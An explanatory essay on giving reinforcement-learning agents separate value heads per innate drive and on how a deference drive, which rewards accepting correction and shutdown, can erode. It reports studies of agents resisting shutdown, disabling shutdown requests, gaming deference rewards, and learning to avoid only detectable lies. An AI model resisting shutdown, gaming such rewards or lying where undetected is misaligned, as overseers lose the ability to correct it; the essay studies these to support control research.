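# Separate value heads for each innate drive, and whether they protect a deference drive

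## A deference drive among other drives, and the critic that weighs them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers often assemble the reward from several parts. A part they fix in advance, which the agent never learns or alters, is called an innate drive, by analogy with hunger or curiosity in animals. An agent with several innate drives has to predict how well its actions will serve them, using either one merged prediction or a separate prediction for each drive.

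That choice interests people who work on AI safety because one of the drives could be a deference drive, which rewards the agent for accepting human correction, instruction and shutdown. They want to see how strongly the drive shapes behaviour, and they don't want it to fade as the agent learns about everything else.

### A robot with four rewards

Suppose an assistant robot tidies a workshop. It earns a task reward for each tool it puts away, a curiosity reward for inspecting an object it has not seen before, a social reward when a person nearby is pleased, and a deference reward when it stops or changes what it is doing because someone asked it to.

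Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, lists confusing reward with value among the common mistakes in the field. Reward is immediate. Walking to the next room for a cloth earns the robot nothing, yet it may be the best move available, because a clean bench comes of it later. So the robot needs an estimate of the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

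$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A value function is a learned prediction of the return. $V(s)$ predicts the return from a state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ predicts the return from taking action $a$ in that state. The critic is the part of the agent that holds the value function. The policy is the part, or the rule, that proposes and selects actions.

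The critic does not have to wait until evening to find out how the day went. It can compare one prediction with the next, which is temporal-difference learning. Suppose the critic gives 2.0 to "carrying a drill across the room" and 5.0 to "standing at the drill's shelf". The robot crosses the room and receives no reward on the way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the earlier prediction should have been about $0 + 0.9 \times 5.0 = 4.5$. The gap of 2.5 is the temporal-difference error:

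$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The critic then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way toward the new one. If that fraction is, say, a tenth, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.25. After many crossings, value has spread backwards from the rewards to the steps that lead to them. The rule for $Q$ has the same form, with the value of the next action in place of $V(s')$.

### A learning part and a steering part

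Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *we need a field of reward function design* that the human brain works along similar lines. Byrnes thinks one part of the brain, including the cortex and basal ganglia, starts with no knowledge and learns skills, concepts and goals, while a much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, steers it. Genes give the steering part a set of drives (pain is bad, eating when hungry is good), and it sends rewards to the learning part. In a brain-like AGI (an artificial general intelligence built on this plan), engineers would write the steering part.

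Byrnes points out that the reward function is a tiny share of an agent's code but has an enormous effect on the result. If the signs of the rewards for winning and losing were swapped in a board-game program, training would produce an expert at losing. Byrnes considers it an open question which drives would make such an agent care about human welfare. Byrnes also grants that the claim about the brain is controversial, and that much of the dispute is over how broadly to use the term "reinforcement learning".

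An agent is corrigible if it stays open to correction, shutdown and modification. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to secure this property with five separate utility heads. Without some counterweight, such as a deference drive, an agent has a reason to resist such intervention, because almost any goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it (Hudson, 2025, *Corrigibility Transformation*).

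Researchers disagree about how much weight that reason carries. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a set of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad replies that nothing harmful was at stake in the task, and that the resistance disappeared when researchers at DeepMind gave three leading models clearer instructions. Thorstad also makes a more general objection that applies directly to agents with several drives. Staying switched on may serve one goal without serving the whole set, depending on which goals the set contains and how much weight each has.

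### One decision through two critics

The robot is emptying a cupboard when someone calls out that it should leave the cupboard alone and come over. These are its predictions of future reward, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| Drive | Keep emptying | Stop and come over |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Curiosity | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Social | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Deference | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 9.0 |

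A merged critic trains on the sum of the four rewards and outputs only the bottom row, 8.0 and 9.0, and the robot stops. A critic with one value head per drive outputs the four rows above. The robot adds them up and also stops.

The behaviour is the same, but separate heads let an observer measure each drive's influence, which is how much the choice would change without its value. Without the deference row, the totals become 8.0 and 4.0, so the robot would have kept emptying the cupboard. The merged critic's 8.0 and 9.0 would look identical in a robot that had no deference drive and came over because it expected a lot of social reward.

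Learning differs in the same way. Suppose the robot stops and receives 4 units of deference reward and 1 of social reward. In its new situation, the heads predict 2.5 for task, 0.5 for curiosity, 1.0 for social and 1.0 for deference. Discounting these predictions by 0.9, adding the rewards and subtracting the old predictions gives errors of +0.25, −0.05, +0.4 and −0.1. The merged critic's error is their sum, +0.5, provided that every head's prediction is for the same next action. So the merged estimate for stopping goes up, while the deference head's error shows that stopping brought slightly less deference reward than predicted.

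Reward decomposition means splitting the reward into named components and learning a value for each. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) does this by giving the critic network one output for each reward component, updating each output with its own component, and recombining the outputs into a total when improving the policy. One of its test agents is a simulated two-legged walker with separate reward components for moving forward, falling, effort and head movement. Byrnes suggested much the same arrangement for brain-like AGI in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*.

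### Where the drives merge

Separate heads keep the drives apart in only part of the agent. The drives still merge in the reward, the shared layers, the decision and the policy.

The usual practice is to merge drives at the reward. In Bista's running example, drones act as flying phone masts, and their reward is a weighted sum of service quality and penalties for energy use, collisions and rule violations. If the safety penalties are too weak, the drones may learn to break the constraints. Separate value heads remove this merge point because each head receives its own reward component before the components are summed.

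A modern critic is a neural network, a stack of layers whose adjustable weights turn an observation into a prediction, and the heads usually sit on top of shared layers. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds a walking robot's critic this way, with one head per sub-reward. Sharing saves work because the heads can use the same information, such as where the walls are. But correcting one head also changes weights that the others rely on, and sometimes a change that improves one head's predictions worsens another's. This is called a gradient conflict, the gradient being the direction in which training pushes the weights. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a single critic on many versions of a reward, notes that under the usual squared-error training, larger rewards produce larger errors and gradients, which can dominate what a shared value function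 learns. Its experiments kept most rewards within a controlled range and showed no extra instability, and it credits reward normalisation with reducing the problem. Engineers can probably reduce this risk, at least when they know the reward scales in advance.

The robot can't both stop and carry on, so its four predictions have to be merged into one choice, usually by adding them. Of the merge points, this one is the least harmful for an observer, who can read the heads just before the addition.

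The policy is harder to inspect than the critic. In many agents, robots especially, a separate policy network picks the actions and the critic only trains it. Once training has combined all the drives in one set of policy weights, those weights don't record which drive produced which behaviour. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) keeps a head and a temporal-difference error for each reward component. When the gradients from two components point in opposing directions, it removes the part of the lower-priority gradient that opposes the higher-priority one. This protects a high-priority drive during the update, but it doesn't make the finished policy any easier to separate into drives, and somebody still has to rank deference near the top.

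### How a deference drive erodes

Erosion means that further learning causes the deference drive to lose influence over what the agent does. It can happen in at least four ways, none of which involves changing the deference reward itself.

The head's predictions can drift while the agent is learning something else. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) study churn, in which each training update also changes the network's outputs for situations outside the training batch. The size of the change depends on the error in the trained situation and on how much the two situations rely on the same weights. They cite a finding by Schaul and colleagues that, in one standard type of agent, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of stored states. Churn in the values also disturbs the policy, which disturbs the next round of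 value learning, and the effects can accumulate.

The workshop robot trains on thousands of tools for every time somebody tells it to stop. If its deference prediction for stopping drops from 5.0 to 3.5 between those commands, stopping totals 7.5 against 8.0 for carrying on, and the robot doesn't stop. The size of that drop is a guess. Churn is as likely to raise the prediction as to lower it, new corrections would retrain the head, and Tang and Berseth reduce churn by penalising changes to outputs outside the batch.

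**Outweighing.** The deference head stays accurate at 5.0, but the robot gets better at tidying, and the task value of carrying on rises from 6.0 to 8.0. Carrying on now outscores deferring, 10.0 to 9.0. Something similar can happen during training when rewards merge early. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model learning to give answers with citations. It improved quickly on citation support, and with fixed weights that reward could dominate the training signal while correctness still lagged. The paper's remedy is to keep shifting weight towards whichever reward is behind. A deference drive might lag simply because people seldom correct the agent.

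**Habit.** An agent can also act without consulting its values. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked the animals' movements. The signal shrank as a movement became predictable from the sound, grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the familiar one, and did not significantly respond to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating dopamine there as the mice moved made them more likely to repeat the action, but stimulating it in the ventral striatum, where dopamine tracks reward, did not. The movement signal was not enough for the mice to learn the task, but it stabilised what they had already learned from reward.

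A policy network that runs without its critic is in a similar position, though the mechanism differs. If the robot has emptied that cupboard every morning for a year, its deference head may correctly assign a higher value to stopping than to continuing while the arm keeps moving.

The agent may game the deference reward by collecting it without deferring in any useful sense. Hudson describes a grid on which an agent walks to a target across a tile that sometimes issues a shutdown request, with a button nearby that disables the requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If it is forbidden to refuse, it detours to press the button. If it is rewarded for accepting shutdown, it loops back over the tile to set off more requests. In Hudson's experiments, rewards of this kind, small or large, rarely if ever produced the intended behaviour. In another grid,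 where the request was to change the agent's goal, large rewards worked much better, but the agent often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went after the fruit that would get it updated.

Hudson's fix is to change what the reward depends on. The agent is free to refuse updates, and each action earns the value it would have had if the agent refused, plus a small bonus $\delta$ (here a constant, not the temporal-difference error) for choosing to accept:

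$$R_C = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}(\text{accept})$$

The bonus arrives whether or not anyone sends a request, so the agent gains nothing by provoking one. This gave a high rate of the intended behaviour on the shutdown grid. Gaming is less clearly a form of "erosion" than the other routes, since the drive's influence may even grow, but the reward is no longer connected to a human who actually wanted something corrected.

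### Two questions for any such agent

There are two questions to ask about an agent with a deference drive. The first is whether an observer can tell from the separate value estimates how much that drive is shaping the agent's present choice. The second is whether the drive still affects what the agent does after another drive's reward changes, the agent learns a new skill, or it goes a month without being corrected.

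Separate value heads can be accurate without ensuring that the robot defers. When tidying outweighs deference, the robot no longer stops, and the heads accurately reflect this. When habit takes over, the heads can still be accurate about the values, but an observer who adds them up would wrongly expect the robot to stop.

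## When summed value heads choose as one critic would

The workshop robot's four prediction errors added up to the merged critic's error only when every head's prediction was for the same next action. An agent that meets this condition picks the same actions as an agent with a merged critic. If the heads make predictions for different next actions, the agent can end up doing nothing.

### Why the values add up

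Let the total reward be a weighted sum of $m$ components, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, and fix a policy $\pi$. Write $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted total of component $i$ alone that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

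The middle step swaps the order of the two sums and moves the weights outside the average, which is allowed because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* proves this line by line and states that each component may be as complicated as the designer likes. For example, a deference reward could depend on who gave the order and how urgent it was. A rule that cancels the task reward whenever the robot ignores an order would not fit the weighted sum, because it multiplies one component by another.

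The derivation uses the same discount factor and policy for every head. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) also requires a shared discount factor. If the task head used 0.99 and the deference head 0.5, no merged critic with a single discount factor would produce the sum of their outputs. Because the policy is shared, the average $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ runs over the same possible futures for every head.

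### Subagents and an arbitrator

Russell and Zimdars (2003) built agents on this principle in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each subagent has its own reward function and learning process. At every step, each subagent sends a central arbitrator one Q-value for each available action. The arbitrator adds the subagents' values for each action and picks the action with the largest sum.

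Russell and Zimdars prefer this to designs in which subagents recommend actions. The workshop robot shows one reason. If its four drives had each cast a vote when the person called, the vote would have tied, with task and curiosity for continuing to empty the cupboard and social and deference for stopping. Q-values also measure how strong each preference is, and their sums were 9.0 for stopping and 8.0 for continuing.

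A subagent can sometimes ignore most of the world, which makes its values easier to learn. *Using Reinforcement Learning and Task Decomposition for Learning to Play Doom* (Kropotov, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car with one module for following the traffic rules and another for driving fast, which needs no information about speed limits.

Whether the agent as a whole behaves well depends on how the subagents learn. Russell and Zimdars compared two standard rules, which differ only in the next action they use. Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) moves each head's estimate toward

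$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning moves it toward

$$r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s', b)$$

which uses whichever next action has the highest value. A merged critic can use Q-learning safely, since the action with its highest value is the one the agent will take once it stops exploring. With several heads, the highest values may belong to different actions, and the agent can take only one of them. Kropotov calls this the "illusion of control". Each head's update treats the head as if it will choose all the later actions, when in fact the arbitrator will. Russell and Zimdars found that subagents using Sarsa produce a globally optimal policy and that subagents using local Q-learning don't.

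Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the positive result in a few lines. Let every head learn its own value for $a^*$, the next action with the largest sum. Adding up the heads' equations gives

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \sum_i w_i Q_i(s',a^*)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_b Q_\Sigma(s',b)\Big]$$

where $Q_\Sigma$ is the weighted sum of the heads. This is the equation that defines the optimal values for a single critic. It has only one solution, so the heads must sum to it.

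Under local Q-learning, the last term becomes $\sum_i w_i \max_b Q_i(s',b)$, a sum of separate maxima. With positive weights, this is at least the maximum of the weighted sum, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every head. The agent therefore overvalues states in which its drives conflict, and these are the states people care about most when one of the drives is deference.

Laroche and colleagues' proof of this guarantee requires every head to see the full state, which removes the saving that made separate subagents attractive. However, they saw no failure to converge in their own experiments with partial views. Another drawback of Sarsa is that its heads learn to predict the returns of a policy that includes the agent's random exploratory actions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that exploring less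 wouldn't solve this, because explaining a choice requires accurate values for the actions the agent normally avoids.

Their alternative lets the agent explore freely but updates every head toward its value for $a^*$. They proved that each head converges to the correct value for its own reward under the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses the same kind of update for a robot that works from a camera image. Each reward component has its own map of values over the image, and the robot acts at the pixel with the highest total.

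| Next action used in each head's update | What the head learns to predict | Is the summed choice optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| The head's own best action (local Q-learning) | Return if this drive alone controlled the agent | Not in general |
| The action the agent takes (Sarsa) | Return under the policy, exploration included | Yes, apart from the exploration |
| The action with the largest sum | Return under the policy without exploration | Yes |

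### An agent that waits for ever

A small example shows how badly local Q-learning can fail. An agent has three actions. "Left" ends the episode with a task reward of 1, "right" ends it with a deference reward of 1, and "wait" leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

The task head gives "left" a value of 1 and "right" a value of 0. After waiting one step, the best action for the task is still "left", so the task head gives "wait" a value of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The deference head swaps the values of "left" and "right", so it also gives "wait" a value of 0.9.

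| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task head | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deference head | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

The agent waits, and since waiting changes nothing, it keeps waiting and never collects any reward. The task head's 0.9 would be correct for an agent that goes left next, and the deference head's for one that goes right next, but no agent can do both. More training won't help, because the heads have already converged.

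When both heads value the action the agent will actually take, their sums match a merged critic's values. If the agent breaks the tie between left and right by going left, the task head values waiting at 0.9 and the deference head values it at 0. The sums are then 1 for left, 1 for right and 0.9 for waiting, so the agent goes left at once. If it started out waiting forever, both heads would learn that waiting is worth 0, and it would soon stop waiting.

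Laroche and colleagues work through this case with any two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. Waiting is worth $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$, so the agent waits whenever that exceeds both rewards. Raising the deference reward breaks the deadlock only if that reward is more than nine times the task reward at a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, or more than ninety-nine times at 0.99. Lowering the discount factor also works, and for equal rewards a value below 0.5 is enough, but the agent then places little value on anything more than a few steps away.

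They call such a state an attractor. Formally, it is a state in which

$$\max_a \sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a) < \gamma \sum_i w_i \max_a Q_i(s,a)$$

They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but the cause is different. A coin toss would save the donkey because its two options are equally good, but it wouldn't save this agent, which values waiting above either alternative. The agent can also wander among similar states without ever finishing anything. In one of their examples, three fruits lie in different directions, and each step toward one is a step away from the other two. With any discount factor above 0.5, the agent walks into a wall forever.

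Attractors can't occur if, for every head, no action is worse than losing a turn. Job scheduling can satisfy that condition. A deference drive usually won't, because finishing the task may remove the chance to defer, as "left" does here.

The problem also appeared when Laroche and colleagues tested several methods on Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits worth 1 point each and two ghosts that cost 10 points on contact. With local Q-learning and a discount of 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount to 0.4 made its play nearly optimal, but noisy rewards then hid the distant fruits. With a discount of 0.9, heads that valued the action with the largest sum did nearly as well and coped much better with noise. They still had trouble finishing the last few fruits, because the ghost penalties outweighed them even when the ghosts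 were far away.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw a similar failure in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure. Their agent with local Q-learning heads stood directly below the treasure and kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Its treasure head gave moving right almost as high a value as moving up. Its gold head added the value of gold the agent could still fetch while the episode continued, though the agent never went to get it. They conclude that this kind of agent can perform arbitrarily badly even with unlimited training.

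### Fruit, pellets and ghosts

The agent in Cliffworld used the basic training rule of the Hybrid Reward Architecture, a well-known design that van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. The design has one value head for each component of a game's reward and chooses actions by summing the heads' values. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that, with local Q-learning, the summed values differ from the true optimal values and generally don't lead to an optimal policy. They accepted this because many small value functions can be much easier to learn than one large one.

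Van Seijen and colleagues first tested their design on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in each episode. The agent had to eat all five as quickly as possible. Its network had one hidden layer of 250 units feeding ten heads, one per location, and a fixed final layer that combined the heads. They compared it with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), the type of agent that had learned many Atari games from pixels, using exactly the same network for both. DQN trained on the error in the combined output, while the new design trained on the error in each head. With each method at its own best settings, the new design did clearly better. When they restricted each head's input to the agent's position and that head's own fruit, the new design improved further, but DQN got worse with the same restriction.

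The two methods did best with different training targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the error. DQN did best when it learned the optimal values. The separate heads did best when each learned the value of moving at random and the agent then took the action with the highest sum. The additivity identity holds exactly in this case, since every head values the same random policy. This method works for finding fruit because a random walk that starts closer to a fruit tends to reach it sooner, so actions that move toward the fruit get higher values. It works less well near danger. Laroche and colleagues note that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge, since a random walker would probably fall off.

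The second test was Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets and fruit in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The agent learned nearly 1,800 general value functions. A general value function can predict any chosen signal, and here each one predicted reaching a particular place in a maze. Each was a small table, so the predictions had no shared layers through which they could disturb one another.

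| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |

The researchers built a lot of knowledge about the game into the agent. They gave it the positions of the objects, sorted by type, instead of the raw screen. To value a pellet or a ghost, the agent took its learned prediction for that object's location and multiplied it by a number. For things Ms. Pac-Man can eat, the multiplier roughly followed the points on offer, such as 10 for a pellet. Touching a ghost costs a life but no points, so the researchers chose −1,000 by hand because it balanced scoring against survival. (The object knowledge alone doesn't explain the scores. A3C, a standard deep learning method, reached only 2,423 from a fixed start with nearly the same processed input.)

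The ghost multiplier is the closest thing in this experiment to a deference drive, because it is fixed and holds the agent back from scoring. The appendix to *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that with the plain sum, the agent climbed to about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values, and the agent couldn't finish levels. The effect grew as the agent learned, even though the multiplier stayed at −1,000.

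So a drive with its own heads, a fixed weight and no shared layers still gained influence during training. The same arithmetic could work against a deference head, which might easily outweigh the other heads in an agent with three tasks left but be outweighed in one with a hundred and fifty.

The researchers fixed the problem by rescaling the combined score values to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost multiplier to −10. Rescaling stops the balance from depending on how many pellets are left, and a designer could do the same for deference. But the additivity identity then no longer holds, because the scale changes from one state to the next. The researchers were also tuning for points, and a designer who tuned a deference weight that way would tend to lower it whenever obedience reduced the score.

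In a final experiment, they added a head that recorded every sequence of actions with which the agent had completed a level without losing a life. When the same level came up again, this head gave the recorded actions a very high value so that the agent would choose them. The agent reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. A designer could give a shutdown command the same power, but another head could also gain that power by mistake if its estimate grew large enough.

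These scores show that separate heads can make a hard game much easier to learn. Nobody tested whether the agent would keep avoiding ghosts if the points changed. An observer also can't use the ghost heads to predict how often the agent will meet a ghost, because those heads describe a player moving at random.

### One policy at a time

Even correctly trained heads describe only the policy they were trained on, which limits what an observer can learn by removing one of them. Suppose the workshop robot can tidy the bench where it stands, for a task reward of 2, or go next door. Next door, it can either answer a waiting person, for a deference reward of 5, or sort tools, for a task reward of 4. Each of these three jobs ends the episode, and the discount is 0.9. The robot goes next door and answers the person, so its heads read:

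| | Tidy the bench | Go next door |
|---|---|---|
| Task head | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Deference head | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 4.5 |

If the deference head is deleted, the robot appears to prefer the bench, 2.0 to 0.0. But if the robot relearns without the deference reward, it learns that sorting tools next door is worth $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, so it goes next door and ignores the person. An observer who only deleted the head might wrongly conclude that without its deference drive the robot would stay where it is and cause no trouble.

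Changing a weight causes the same problem. With the deference weight halved, going next door scores 2.25 and the bench scores 2.0, so the robot still sets off, apparently to answer the person. But the 2.25 is the value of going next door and answering. When the robot arrives, it sorts tools instead, because that is worth 4.0 and answering is worth 2.5.

In SAC-D, the method from *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the heads can score the current policy under any set of weights, but they don't predict what the agent will do after it relearns with those weights. The paper lists this among the method's limits. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also takes the policy as given. It splits predictions by time step so that an observer can see when each outcome should arrive.

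Fatemi and Tavakoli go further, writing that a single channel's value can't be interpreted as, say, the expected return from that channel's rewards, and that the values are meaningful only when recombined. This seems too strong for ordinary value heads, since Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each head can converge to that return under the optimal policy. But it is a fair warning about an agent that is still learning, because its heads may hold predictions for several policies it has since abandoned.

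The dependence on policy also affects erosion. Suppose the reward for sorting tools next door rises from 4 to 6. The robot stops answering the person, and once its heads have adjusted to the new behavior, the deference value of going next door drops from 4.5 to 0. The deference reward hasn't changed, and the new value is accurate because the robot no longer defers there. Deference therefore gives the robot no reason to go next door in the first place.

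A deference head with local Q-learning would keep its value of 4.5, because its updates ignore what the other drives make the robot do. But the robot would still sort the tools on arrival, so keeping the 4.5 would not protect deference in practice. The robot would also value the trip at $5.4 + 4.5 = 9.9$, when it can earn at most 5.4, and an observer who read the 4.5 would wrongly expect it to answer the person.

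## Byrnes's proposal for a vector of values in a brain-like AGI

The designers of the game-playing agents split the value function because many small predictions were easier to learn than one large one. Steven Byrnes wanted separate values so that people could see why a powerful agent likes a plan and change what it likes without retraining it. He proposed this in 2021 in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, which he labelled brainstorming by someone still learning the field. In an update that August, he wrote that he now thought the brain does more or less the same thing.

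Byrnes had two complaints about a merged critic. First, its output doesn't show why the AGI values a thought. Suppose an engineer finds that an AGI is thinking about how to reorganise its own thinking. It might be looking for a better way to work, or planning to sabotage the tools that people use to inspect it. In either case, the engineer would see that the thought has a high value but not why. Second, when engineers change a reward, the agent's behaviour takes a long time to adjust.

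### Separate values, one policy

In Byrnes's design, the critic learns a separate value for each reward component from that component's temporal-difference error $\delta_i$. The agent compares plans by adding up these values, and the designer can give each one a weight $w_i$. The policy still learns from a single number, the summed error $\delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. With every weight at 1, the agent should behave exactly as it would with a merged critic.

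Byrnes leaves the policy unchanged because he thinks reward has two functions. It helps the agent choose among plans that have already come to mind, which he calls pruning. It also shapes which plans come to mind, which he calls babbling, since there are far too many to consider them all. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, the value output is used for pruning and the policy output for babbling. For pruning, the values can stay separate until the agent compares plans, when they are added together.

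Byrnes sees no efficient way to keep the drives separate for babbling. A policy for each reward would take several times as much computation. In a brain-like system, it would be something like growing several neocortexes in parallel, with no obvious way to blend them. But having twenty value outputs instead of one should add only a few per cent to the computation, because the connections to the final layer are a tiny part of most networks. These are guesses, and Byrnes hadn't built anything to test them.

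### A deleted reward on a five-step chain

To illustrate the delay, Byrnes imagines that an alien removes your desire to be admired by people you look up to. Friends you look up to enjoy your next joke, but you feel nothing. After a few more jokes you stop telling them, and later you stop seeking out those friends. Finally, you give up watching football, which you had never realised you watched to fit in. The habits furthest from the deleted reward take longest to fade.

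Suppose the workshop robot can either stay where it is and sweep the floor, which is worth 3, or walk five steps down a corridor. It can't turn back once it sets off. The last step earns 2 units of task reward for shelving a tool there and 10 units of social reward for keeping a visitor company. The discount factor is 0.9, and each visit completely replaces the old estimate.

The visitor complains, and the engineers delete the social reward. A merged critic then holds these values for the robot's position before each step:

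| Trips since the change | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.87 | 8.75 | 9.72 | 10.80 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 7.87 | 8.75 | 9.72 | 10.80 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7.87 | 8.75 | 9.72 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7.87 | 8.75 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 7.87 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

The correction moves back one step per trip, so the robot bothers the visitor five more times before it compares 1.31 with 3 and sweeps the floor instead. This is the fastest case. If each visit moved an estimate only a tenth of the way to its new target, the robot would make about sixty trips.

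With separate heads, the value of 7.87 at the start consists of 1.31 from the task head and 6.56 from the social head. When the engineers set the social weight to zero, the total immediately drops to 1.31 and the robot makes no more trips. The new total is exact because the robot has no choices to make along the corridor. If the new weights would change a later choice, the remaining heads would still give values for the old policy.

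Byrnes cares about the delay because he would be surprised if anyone could train an early AGI in under a year, and developers couldn't restart training that slow every time a reward turned out to be wrong. He compares the weights to a steering wheel, since a driver can't wait days for the wheels to respond.

One commenter replied that only some agents have this problem, because an agent that plans with a model of the world can look ahead, see that admiration no longer brings reward, and change its behavior immediately. Psychologists test whether a mouse is planning by changing the reward at the end of a maze and seeing whether the mouse has to reach it several times before it behaves differently. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a planning agent could keep its knowledge of how the world works, but they expect it to need many observations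 of the new reward before its policy adapts.

Both can be right, depending on whether the engineers give the planner the new reward rule or leave it to learn the rule. Even a planner with the new rule may look only a few steps ahead and use the critic's estimate for the rest. If the robot looked three steps down the corridor and used a merged critic's estimate from there, it would get the old value of 10.80 and set off as before.

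Another commenter pointed out that researchers already used successor features to change rewards quickly. The agent learns to predict how much of each listed feature of the world it will encounter, so changing the reward only requires changing the weights on those features. The control half of Byrnes's proposal therefore had precedents in machine learning.

### Tracing a plan back to its drives

Byrnes expects the heads to show where a plan's value comes from, even when its connection to an innate drive is indirect. An AGI might like a way of brainstorming because it helps with proving theorems, which helps with debugging code, and so on through ten more links to some innate drive. An engineer could identify that drive without understanding the thought. Separate heads could also distinguish closely related rewards, such as one for obeying yesterday's command and one for obeying last week's.

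Temporal-difference learning supports this because each head passes back only its own reward. The first step down the corridor gives no reward, but the two heads' values for that step correctly show how much of its value is social.

Tracing a plan's value to a drive is harder when the plan serves several. Suppose the robot is considering fetching a ladder. The plan is worth 4 to the task head, because the ladder will help the robot reach a shelf, and 3 to the deference head, because somebody asked for the ladder. The alternative is worth 2, all from curiosity. If the engineer removes the deference value, the robot still fetches the ladder, 4 to 2. If the engineer removes the task value instead, it still does, 3 to 2. Removing one drive at a time therefore shows no influence from either, although the robot would leave the ladder if both were removed. The plan's value has no single source,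 so the engineer would have to remove drives in groups. Twenty drives form more than a million possible groups, too many to check, but checking a few suspicious ones might be enough.

A head can also accurately predict a reward that doesn't match its label. In *we need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are equivalent because the penalty depends on somebody detecting the lie. The "honesty" head would therefore learn to predict detection. If the agent came up with a lie that nobody would ever discover, the head would correctly predict no penalty.

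### Habits that new weights don't reach

Byrnes acknowledges that changing the weights doesn't change the policy. After the alien's visit, it would still occur to you to tell a joke, and sometimes you would tell it out of habit. But he argues that as soon as you considered the idea, you would find it unappealing and drop it. He thinks this is probably enough to make the design a useful part of a control system, because an AGI is only really dangerous when it comes up with clever plans that its programmers didn't think of, and such planning almost certainly has to go through the critic, at least in a brain-like design. He doesn't claim that this solves the control problem.

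This is a reasonable answer for new plans, but it doesn't cover dangerous habits. An agent that has skipped the same approval step a thousand times can skip it again without forming a new plan. Many robots also run a policy network without a critic, so nothing in them can block the habit.

The reply also works better for turning a drive down than for turning one up. If the engineers lower a weight, the critic can reject whatever the policy suggests, but raising the deference weight helps only when the policy suggests deferring. If nobody has interrupted a robot for a year, its policy may no longer suggest stopping, and then even a very large deference weight has no effect.

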